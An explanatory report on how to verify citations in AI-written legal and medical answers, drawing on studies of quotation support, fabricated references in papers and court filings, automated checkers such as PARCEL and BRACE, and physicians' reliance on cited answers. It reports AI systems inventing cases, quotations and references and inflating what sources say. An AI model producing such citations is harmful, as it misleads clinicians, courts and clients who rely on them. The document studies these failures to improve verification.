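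*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models back clinical answers with exact quotations. To select the sentences to test, software removes the citations, splits the remaining text into sentences and drops fragments of fewer than 15 characters. A language model then discards sentences that make no checkable clinical claim, such as introductions, questions and refusals to answer. This left 658 of the 674 sentences that Claude Opus 5 wrote, but only 345 of 792 from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which often put quoted evidence where its own claims should have been.

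Each claim also has to make sense on its own. In the invented answer, "it" has to become "ibuprofen" and "below 30" has to become "at filtration rates below 30 millilitres a minute". Whoever rewrites the claim should change nothing else, because dropping a word like "usually" creates a stronger claim that the source may not support. Zhang and colleagues avoided this risk by leaving the sentences unchanged and showing the language-model judge the original question. They told the judge to use the question only to understand the claim, not as evidence for it. This is sensible because a doctor's question may contain a mistaken assumption that the system repeats.

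### Finding the citation for each claim

The evaluator next has to decide which claims a citation covers. Zhang and colleagues count a citation only towards the nearest claim before it. Under this rule, only 49.6 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation, because the model tends to put all its citations at the end of the answer. If a citation could cover up to five preceding claims, the figure would be 86.3 per cent. The stricter rule is better for a busy reader, who cannot tell which of five citations at the end of a paragraph to check for each sentence.

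A claim without a citation may still be true, and some claims hardly need one. The evaluator should mark the claim as uncited and look for a source if the conclusion depends on it.

### Confirming that the source exists

The evaluator should look for the source outside the system that cited it. For a scientific paper, this usually means searching for its DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give an article, and comparing the registered title with the one in the citation. For a court decision, it means looking up the volume and page in a legal database and checking the names of the parties, the court and the date.

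Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues automated the comparison for 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers, mostly in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), the software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8 per cent were fictitious. They did not confirm the rest, so an evaluator should search by hand for a flagged reference before accusing the author. The software compared only references with a DOI, so it could not catch an invented paper cited without one.

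Topaz's team found suspect references in one in 435 papers in early 2026, up from about one in 1,600 in 2023. Fabrication seems to be more common in medicine. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports another Columbia study, which found fabricated references in one in 277 papers in the PubMed database in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated, meaning that a language model had made them up. None of these surveys can show that an AI system produced a particular fake, and Spider's Web notes that authors' own errors may explain some of the fakes.

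Newer models seem to invent far fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on an analysis that gave old test questions to 20 models released since mid-2024. The newer ones almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis had not been peer reviewed, and Topaz pointed out that fabricated references in published papers have still increased, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. An evaluator rarely knows which model an author used, so a check that takes a minute or two is still worth doing.

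Fabricated references also reach paying clients. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar case at another large accounting firm.

### Fabricated citations in court

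Court filings are the best-documented examples, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case and the judge often explains in writing what went wrong. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

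New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The recent figures may still rise as he adds decisions. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many people have used AI to write filings without getting caught. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that some entries record only a warning. By its count in October, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

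In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer kept submitting false citations despite several warnings. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, and Judge Failla found that 14 of them did not exist. When she ordered him to explain, his response included another false citation. While she was still considering whether to punish him, he filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case. He said under oath that he had found cases through an internet search and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, though he admitted he had access to legal research tools through a bar library.

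In February 2026 Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, and she entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had uncovered the false citations. She did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing. She held that he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read, even if she accepted his whole account.

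The three rounds of AI review could not replace looking up 60 cases. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, made a related mistake after their opponents questioned the citations. They gave the court what appeared to be copies of the missing decisions, but according to Charlotin's entry, ChatGPT had written those as well. The volume and page number given for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, belonged to a different case, so an evaluator has to match the names as well as the numbers.

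Checking only whether the cited cases existed would have missed almost half the errors in one analysis of US filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts Can Standardize a Response* reports that a company called LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were fabricated citations, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites the Fifth Circuit's remark in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law.

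Courts punish these errors too. At the end of 2025, a court in Cook County, Illinois, found fourteen misrepresented legal propositions in one brief. The court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 towards the other side's legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

### Tools that search real cases

Legal publishers sell research tools that search a collection of real cases before answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, which should make invented cases rarer. Researchers at Stanford tested several of these tools in 2024, and Magesh and colleagues published the results in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it, so a tool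 could have a high hallucination rate without inventing any cases.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the companies have had two years to improve their products, but court decisions show that the errors still occur. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool sold by the publisher of Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the Sixth Circuit's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". By Vaquill's count, 30 to 40 US entries in Charlotin's database name a product sold to lawyers, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such tools fail.

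Recent tests suggest that general-purpose models now have difficulty quoting enough evidence for their claims. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the relevant documents, most quoted accurately but often too little to establish what they had written.

### Confirming that the quotation is exact

If an answer quotes a source, software can search the source for the quoted words. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a system that writes explanations from patients' records, because a model may misquote a record even when its input includes the record.

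When checking quotations against their sources, Zhang and colleagues ignore differences in capitals, spacing and similar formatting, because requiring identical characters would reject a quotation with a curly apostrophe where the source has a straight one. They also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation if the pieces on either side appear in the source in the same order. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed under these rules, and 99.5 per cent matched character for character. The pass rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 69 per cent.

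An ellipsis is worth checking against the source, because the omitted words can reverse the meaning. "Ibuprofen is … recommended for these patients" would pass the software's test against a guideline that reads "Ibuprofen is not recommended for these patients". A quotation with no ellipsis can also mislead if it starts in the wrong place. Suppose a judge writes "The tenant argues that the notice was invalid" and then rejects the argument. Quoting only "the notice was invalid" would match the judgment's wording exactly but suggest the opposite of what the court decided.

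### Strict and partial support

The evaluator can now read the source and check whether it entails the claim. Zhang and colleagues allow four answers: the quotations support every point in the claim, support only some points, support none, or contradict the claim. *When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses similar labels for legal claims and also separates contradiction from silence. Unlike a silent source, which only leaves the claim without support, a contradiction gives the reader some reason to think the claim is false.

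A claim passes a strict standard only if the source establishes all of it, while a lenient standard accepts partial support. The lenient standard barely distinguishes current models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, eleven of the fourteen models scored above 98 per cent on it, counting only claims with an exact quotation. On the strict standard, scores for all fourteen ranged from 33.8 to 79 per cent. Professionals also need strict support, since a doctor who can verify the drug but not the dose still cannot write the prescription. A verdict of partial support is still useful because it shows the reader which details to look for.

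The result also depends on how much of the source the evaluator reads. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only the question, the claim and the quotations attached to the claim, which suited their aim of finding out whether a clinician could verify an answer on the spot. A failure on this test does not show that the whole document lacks the evidence.

### How fourteen models performed

Zhang and colleagues selected 74 subsections from four American Heart Association and American Diabetes Association clinical guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. From each subsection, they had a language model write a factual question, a question that described a patient, and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient, for a total of 222. For each question, they gave all fourteen models the same guideline sections and told them to answer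 in two or three short sentences and attach a short, exact quotation to every claim.

The researchers counted how many claims survived each check. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Claims remaining | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 658 | 536 |
| With at least one exact quotation | 645 (98.0%) | 527 (98.3%) |
| At least partly supported by the quotations | 643 (97.7%) | 527 (98.3%) |
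| Fully supported by the quotations | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) |
| Fully supported after a search for missing evidence | 560 (85.1%) | 497 (92.7%) |

Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 645 of its 658 claims. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 claims (37.1 per cent of the 658), partly supported 399 and did not support two.

In 345 of the partly supported claims, the only problem was a detail that the quotations did not mention. The researchers had a language model look for text that would support each whole claim in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. It found such text for 316 of them, and software confirmed that the text was in those sections. Adding these to the original 244 gives 560 claims, or 85.1 per cent.

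Of the remaining 98 claims, 13 had no exact quotation, 54 overstated what the quotations established, and 31 contained details for which the researchers found no evidence. This last group should concern a reader most, because the details may have come from the model's training or been made up.

Most of the model's failures therefore came from quoting too little. A clinician who reads only the quotations can verify 37.1 per cent of the claims, but one with time to read the guideline sections could verify up to 85.1 per cent. The second figure is less certain, because two human annotators checked a sample of the support judgements but none of the recovered evidence. The presence of the evidence also does not show that Claude Opus 5 relied on it; showing that requires a different kind of test.

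GPT-5.4 did much better on quotations, with 75.6 per cent of its claims fully supported. Including the missing evidence shrinks the gap between the two models from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which contain more details to support, but this explains only part of the difference. Among claims of fewer than 25 words that had an exact quotation, the judge fully accepted 59.3 per cent from Claude Opus 5 and 81 per cent from GPT-5.4.

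The headline figure for Claude Opus 5 is the lowest from three runs of the test. The other two gave 43.4 and 43.2 per cent. Changing the instructions had a larger effect than rerunning the test. When the researchers asked for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, instead of a "short" one, the figure rose to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Anyone who uses such a system can make the same request.

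GPT-5 mini scored highest in the main run, at 78.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest, at 13.2 per cent. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had written the questions from the guidelines and supplied the relevant sections. The documents may not answer a real question, and a model is then more likely to write something that no quotation can support.

SourceCheckup, a system that Wu and colleagues described in 2025, checks whether the web pages a language model cites support its answers to medical questions. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as showing that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, SourceCheckup rated about 30 per cent of individual statements as unsupported and nearly half of the responses as not fully supported.

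The second figure is higher because a single unsupported statement counts against the whole response. If each of five statements had an independent 90 per cent chance of being supported, 41 per cent of responses would contain at least one unsupported statement. SourceCheckup's figure for individual statements is more comparable to Zhang and colleagues' 85.1 per cent than to their 37.1 per cent, because SourceCheckup compares statements with whole pages rather than short quotations. The questions, models and judges all differed, so the two studies cannot show whether citations improved between them.

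### Four ways to fall short

Zhang and colleagues sort the claims that lacked full support into four types. The most common is an unsupported addition. In their example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The quotation includes the dose and the purpose but not when to start.

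The first row of the table comes from that example, and the other three are invented variations on it. The last column shows the total of the paper's counts for all fourteen models.

| Failure | What the quotation establishes | What the claim adds or changes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Doctors should tell her about 81 mg of aspirin a day | She should start at 12 weeks | 2,725 |
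| Inflated strength | Doctors may consider aspirin | Doctors must prescribe aspirin | 293 |
| Inflated scope | Aspirin is suitable for pregnant women with high blood pressure | Aspirin is suitable for all pregnant women | 115 |
| Association stated as cause | Women who took aspirin had preeclampsia less often | Aspirin prevented preeclampsia | 12 |

Unsupported additions made up 87 per cent of the total. The true share is slightly higher, because when a claim both added a detail and overstated the source, the judge counted it only as an overstatement. Only two of the 7,049 claims that had an exact quotation contradicted the source outright.

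The other three types are rarer but may be more dangerous, because the source does discuss the point and a quick reader will recognise the words. Changing "may consider" to "must" turns a weak recommendation into a strong one, which in medicine can take away a choice the guideline left to the patient. Lawyers make the same mistake if they present a judge's power to exclude evidence as a duty to exclude it. Omitting a single phrase, such as "with high blood pressure", can inflate a claim's scope. The last type is a causal claim that the researchers' method can't support. Women who chose to take aspirin may also have had better medical care, so a study that only observed them can't show that aspirin caused any difference in their health, whereas a randomised trial could.

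For an unsupported addition, the evaluator should search the rest of the document. Zhang and colleagues' model found the missing evidence there more than 90% of the time for most of the systems they tested. More reading will rarely turn up support for an overstatement, so the simplest solution is to restore the source's own wording.

### Supported claims that are wrong

A claim can pass all these checks and still be false because its source is wrong or out of date. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force encouraged men aged 45 to 79 to take aspirin to prevent a first heart attack if the likely benefit outweighed the risk of bleeding. In 2022, after further trials, it advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking aspirin for this purpose. An AI system that cites the 2009 advice today may quote it accurately and still mislead a 70-year-old man. The evaluator therefore has to check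 that a source is current, as a lawyer checks that no higher court has overruled a decision.

A claim may be right even if the cited source doesn't support it. Doctors usually start aspirin after 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, so the detail missing from Claude Opus 5's quotation was sound advice. Deleting every unsupported claim would have removed something the patient needed to know. It is better to look for a source that supports the detail, and to omit the detail only if there is no such source or no time to look.

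## How reliably software and readers catch unsupported claims

An AI system's answer to a legal or medical question may contain a dozen claims, and a long report may contain hundreds. A colleague or software, usually another language model, often checks these claims against the sources, but both miss some unsupported ones.

### PARCEL

Demir and Canbaz created PARCEL, a set of test claims about court decisions, to measure how well language models check legal citations. The claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the brief notes in brackets that American lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided. Each note makes a short claim about one decision, so a checker has only one text to compare it with.

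The researchers first had a language model extract more than 700 of these remarks from 85 briefs filed with the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. They dropped direct quotations and simple summaries of facts, and kept 180 as examples of style. A language model then read 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025 and wrote up to ten supported claims about each, 849 in total.

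Given the full decision, the model then altered these claims in seven ways. Four alterations produced refuted claims, which the decision contradicts, and three produced not-found claims, which it neither supports nor contradicts. The last column of the table gives the average share of claims that seven language models labelled correctly as checkers.

| Type | Alteration | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
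| Refuted | Changes a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Refuted | Reverses the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
| Refuted | Swaps a name or statute for another in the same decision | 91% |
| Refuted | Attributes the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| Not found | Adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | 81% |
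| Not found | States that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never mentions | 80% |
| Not found | Adds a relevant precedent that the decision never mentions | 72% |

The finished set has 3,396 claims, of which a quarter are supported, half are refuted and a quarter are not found. Each checker received a full decision, one claim and brief instructions without worked examples, then chose one of the three labels.

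The checkers did best when the altered words clashed with a specific passage. They had more trouble telling which judge was speaking. Two of them recognised only 77 per cent of the claims that confused the majority with a dissent, a mistake a lawyer would make by citing Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* as the law. On average, the checkers recognised added precedents least often, largely because one model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised only 24 per cent of them. The other six averaged about 83 per cent.

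### Why accuracy hides the false entailment rate

The most harmful mistake for a reader is a false entailment, in which the checker marks an unsupported claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz calculate the false entailment rate for all unsupported claims, and separately for refuted claims and not-found claims.

| Checker | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
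| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 97% | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.42% | 48.76% |

On average, the seven models used as checkers accepted 15.4 per cent of claims not found in the decision, but only 4.3 per cent of refuted claims. Without Llama, the first figure falls to 9.9 per cent. Every model accepted not-found claims more often than refuted ones. A checker can catch a refuted claim by finding a sentence that contradicts it, but it has to read the whole decision to establish that something is missing.

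Accuracy hides this weakness partly because not-found claims make up only a quarter of the test. Llama accepted almost half of them, which lowered its accuracy by only 12 percentage points. Accuracy also counts all wrong labels equally. GLM-4.7 mislabelled about 21 per cent of not-found claims, but it labelled more than half of those "refuted", which is wrong but still warns the reader.

The overall false entailment rate depends on the mix of claims in the test. GLM-4.7 has a lower rate than Kimi K2 Thinking, 3.97 per cent against 4.36, in a test with two refuted claims for every not-found one (a claim absent from its source). Real answers may have a very different mix. In Zhang and colleagues' clinical test, unsupported additions were common and outright contradictions very rare. Kimi would be the safer checker for answers like those, because it accepts fewer not-found claims. Anyone choosing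 a checker should therefore ask for its false entailment rate on not-found claims.

### Legal knowledge in place of the text

At least six of the seven models mislabelled each of 27 claims. Demir and Canbaz checked these claims by hand and found that the models sometimes accepted a claim because it was good law, even though the decision did not contain it.

One claim describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision does not use those words and states only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers leaving the scene of such an accident. Models with knowledge of the statute tended to mark the claim as supported.

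A lawyer might reasonably object that the models were right. The decision and the statute together establish the claim, and a New York judge would readily accept the description. The label "not found" is correct only under PARCEL's rule that the decision must establish the claim by itself.

The rule is still a good one for a checker, because the reader cannot see when a model has relied on its memory. The model happened to remember section 600 correctly, but a legislature can amend a statute after the model's training ends, and a model that only half-remembers a statute gives an equally confident verdict. It would be better if the model noted that the claim follows from the decision and the statute together, so that the evaluator could add the statute to the citation and check its current wording.

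### Limits of synthetic claims

PARCEL's labels depend on how a model wrote each claim. If the model tried to invent a detail missing from the decision but chose one that the decision does mention, a checker would lose points for correctly marking the claim as supported. Even a few such errors would matter, because the best checker is within three points of a perfect score.

To build the test, the researchers used that same checker, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract the parentheticals from the briefs, and they seem to have used it to write the claims as well. A model may be better at judging text in its own style, which could explain part of Gemini's lead.

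The proportions of supported and unsupported claims are artificial too. Lawyers nearly always cite authorities in support of a point, so Demir and Canbaz had to manufacture most of the false claims, and three-quarters of PARCEL is unsupported. The decisions all come from one court, and the researchers left out very short ones and any that triggered the models' safety filters, such as those with detailed accounts of killings or sexual violence. All seven checkers came out before 2026, so newer models may do better. The finding most likely to carry over is that checkers have more trouble detecting that a source lacks support for a claim than that it contradicts the claim.

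### A hundred claims, ten of them absent

Suppose an AI system writes a memorandum with 100 cited claims, and 10 of them do not appear in their sources. A checker with PARCEL's average rate for not-found claims will pass 10 × 0.154, or about 1.5 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.154)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

| Checker | Not-found claims accepted | Average number passed | Chance that at least one passes |
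|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the seven | 3.67% | 0.4 | 31% |
| Average | 15.4% | 1.5 | 81% |
| Worst of the seven | 48.76% | 4.9 | 99.9% |

Even with the best checker, nearly a third of such memoranda would keep an unsupported claim after the check.

The last column assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent, so missing one claim makes it no more likely to miss the next. Mistakes may instead cluster, for example if all ten claims describe the same statute and the checker fills in the details from memory. In the extreme case, the checker would either miss all ten unsupported claims in the memorandum or catch them all. The average number missed would still be 1.5, but the chance of missing any would fall to 15.4 per cent.

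The check is useful despite these misses. The seven models rejected 2.2 per cent of supported claims, so the average checker would wrongly flag about two of the other 90. An evaluator would have ten or eleven flagged claims to read by hand, and eight or nine of the flags would be right. The missed claims would be among the 90 or so that passed, so the evaluator should also reread any claim on which the conclusion depends, even if the checker passed it.

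A second checker would help most if it made different mistakes. If it also accepted 15.4 per cent of absent claims, independently of the first, both would accept only 2.4 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten got through would drop from 81 per cent with one checker to 21 per cent with two.

Language models' errors are not fully independent. All seven models mislabelled the same eight claims in PARCEL, whereas the expected number would have been far below one if their errors had been independent. But the overlap was limited, as only 290 of the 3,396 claims were mislabelled by three or more models. Demir and Canbaz suggest using majority votes or a chain of checkers, but they did not test either.

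A majority vote is a poor choice for an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false entailments, because two checkers that miss an error can outvote one that catches it. Rereading every claim that any checker objects to is safer, though this produces more false alarms. The second checker doesn't have to be a language model. Of the alterations, the seven models had the most trouble catching precedents that the decision never mentions, but searching the decision's text for the case name would catch most of them.

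### Checking a statement against two texts

Claims about a patient often need support from two texts. For example, if an AI system states that a patient's heart is not enlarged and cites a sentence from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, both the cited sentence and the patient's X-ray report have to support the statement.

In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) trained checkers to compare a statement with both texts. The checkers do not see the X-ray, so they would repeat any mistake in the radiologist's report.

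The researchers' method, BRACE, produces training examples automatically. For each finding in a patient's report, it makes one example in which the report and the cited sentence both support the statement, one in which the report contradicts it, and two in which the cited sentence does not support it. Some supported and contradicted examples share the same statement and citation and differ only in the report, so a checker must use the report to tell them apart. The training set had 27,368 examples based on the records of 3,370 patients.

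Software extracted the findings from the reports, and two language models had to agree before a Radiopaedia sentence counted as support. Two radiologists then labelled a sample of the test reports. Both agreed with the software almost as closely (a kappa of at least 0.91) as they did with each other (0.952).

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set each checker's threshold so that it accepted 90 per cent of the supported test examples, then gave the checkers AI-written statements about X-rays. Checkers trained with BRACE accepted an average of 23.9 per cent of the statements that the report contradicted. Checkers whose training included no contradicted examples accepted 83 per cent, even though they had passed the usual tests, in which researchers remove or replace the citation but leave the report unchanged.

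General-purpose language models, which had no special training for the task, failed in the opposite way. They read the report about as well as the specialised checkers did. But when a statement agreed with the report and had an unsuitable citation, they accepted it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for the specialised checkers.

In a separate test, the researchers paired each supported example with an unsupported one and counted how often a checker gave the supported one the higher score. A checker that guessed at random would do so 50 per cent of the time.

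| What differed between the two examples | Five general-purpose models | Checkers trained with BRACE |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's report | 88.3–92.5% | 89.7–92.7% |
| The cited sentence | 62.7–82.8% | 99.4–100% |

The general-purpose models' mistake resembles the one over section 600. In both cases, a model accepted a statement that was true, or probably true, even though its citation did not support it. An evaluator who uses a general-purpose model might therefore do better to run two separate checks, one with only the patient's record and one with only the cited source, though the study did not test this.

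The overall score hid the problem, as accuracy did in PARCEL. A simple word-matching program scored higher than every general-purpose model, even though it never received the patient's report. Almost three-quarters of the unsupported examples in that test had an unsuitable citation, which the program could detect without knowing anything about the patient.

The specialised checkers were weakest on fractures, where some did little better than guessing. In the constructed test, they accepted only 5.8 to 14.5 per cent of contradicted examples, well below the 23.9 per cent for statements by AI systems. The two sets of statements came from partly different hospitals, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a checker will do as well in use as on examples built for a test.

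### Citations and doctors' decisions

A citation can help a reader find the passage that reveals a mistake, or it can make the mistake more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and record what readers do with them, not just ask them about trust.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, the physician saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The researchers told the physicians to judge the support separately from whether they thought the AI's answer was correct.

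The system raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one of the 46 did worse with it. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The next table covers the decisions in which either the physician or the system was right at first, but not both.

| First answers | What the physician then did | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
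|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the system was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the system's answer, and in 2 of 25 where none seemed to.

These results don't establish that the citations caused those 15 mistakes. Every physician saw citations, so no comparison group saw the answer alone, and the physicians themselves decided which sources looked supportive. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to find support for the system's answer and to switch to it. The second row of the table is also based on only 48 decisions.

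The physicians had good reason to take supportive sources seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them judged that the sources supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time when they did not. Readers who follow well-supported answers will usually benefit, which makes the exceptions hard to catch. A physician who had a good reason for the original answer should look for evidence against the system's answer before switching, since a citation shows only one side of the evidence.

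### When readers notice a mismatch

Citations seem to help more when they show the reader the discrepancy. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot's statements about data when they were presented with citations to the underlying records, with the code behind the analysis, or with no explanation. Participants rated incorrect statements as less accurate when they came with citations than when they came with code or no explanation. Both citations and code tended to raise the accuracy ratings of correct statements.

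The participants' comments suggest this was because the citations highlighted the inconsistency between a statement and the data, whereas participants had to trace the code's logic themselves. Some could not find the error, and one accepted the statements because they mostly matched the code's output. These results are accuracy ratings, which measure error detection more closely than trust ratings do, but a participant could give a statement a low rating without identifying what was wrong with it.

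The dermatologists had a harder task because their sources were passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Such a passage can be accurate and relevant without settling which answer fits the patient, and highlighting reveals that problem less easily than it reveals a wrong number.

Written explanations have had weaker effects. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), one group of participants read explanations of the AI system's verdicts, another read explanations of its uncertainty, and a third read none. The system was right about some claims and wrong about others, and participants chose whether to accept its prediction or do more research.

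*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports results for the same three groups. Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none. They reported using the explanations only slightly more often when the system was right (55.5 per cent of the time) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent). The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to be better at helping people decide whether to agree with the system, but the two kinds did not differ as predicted. Some participants found errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence.

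Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of each group consulted it, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the researchers chose the errors and assigned them at random, this trial is stronger evidence that bad advice harms decisions than the dermatology study is. It did not compare advice with and without citations.

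### Studies that measured trust

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study on cancers of the urinary tract and male reproductive organs. Thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that searches medical guidelines and shows a preview of each source beside its answer. According to *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, UroBot was GPT-4o with a search system added.

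| Urologists' assessments over ten cases | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Sources properly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more. About 28 per cent of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist, and 83 per cent did not point to a specific section. UroBot's citations led to the right subsection and page.

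The first row of the table describes the chatbots' recommendations, not whether urologists made better decisions or caught more errors with UroBot. UroBot gave better answers than ChatGPT and also displayed its sources more clearly, so the study cannot separate the display's effect on trust from that of the better answers. A stronger test would show urologists the same recommendations, including the wrong 27 per cent, with and without the source previews.

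In a larger trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues tested whether clinicians trust a treatment recommendation more when software splits it into separate claims and links each one to a guideline. They collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians and found a large increase in trust compared with traditional explanations. Such ratings can show that clinicians like the format, but greater trust is an improvement only when the recommendation deserves it.

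PaperTrail, a program with a similar format, had the opposite effect on trust. It divides an AI system's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims, then shows which claims in the answer match the papers, which lack support, and which relevant claims the answer left out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the program on researchers and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on plans for missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source passages.

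| Average for 26 participants | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI draft (1 means unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the finished work (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, but the differences in similarity and confidence were not. Participants trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text.

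Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a crowded interface distracted participants from editing. Participants also had only about 20 minutes for each text, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. They were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 for reasons such as finishing too quickly or typing gibberish.

The study did not measure whether the finished texts were more accurate. The similarity score doesn't show this, because someone can correct a crucial number and barely change the score, or rewrite the whole text and leave every error in place. It is also unclear whether the participants' lower trust was deserved, because PaperTrail uses language models to extract and match claims and can flag a sound claim or miss a bad one.

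EviGen predicts illnesses from patients' records and quotes the evidence. A pilot study of it shows how ratings can fail to reflect accuracy. Li and colleagues asked seven medical students to rate three formats out of 5. EviGen's full explanations averaged 3.49, ordinary explanations by a language model 3.34, and predictions with a bare list of evidence 2.71. Six students preferred EviGen, though they found the ordinary explanations easier to use.

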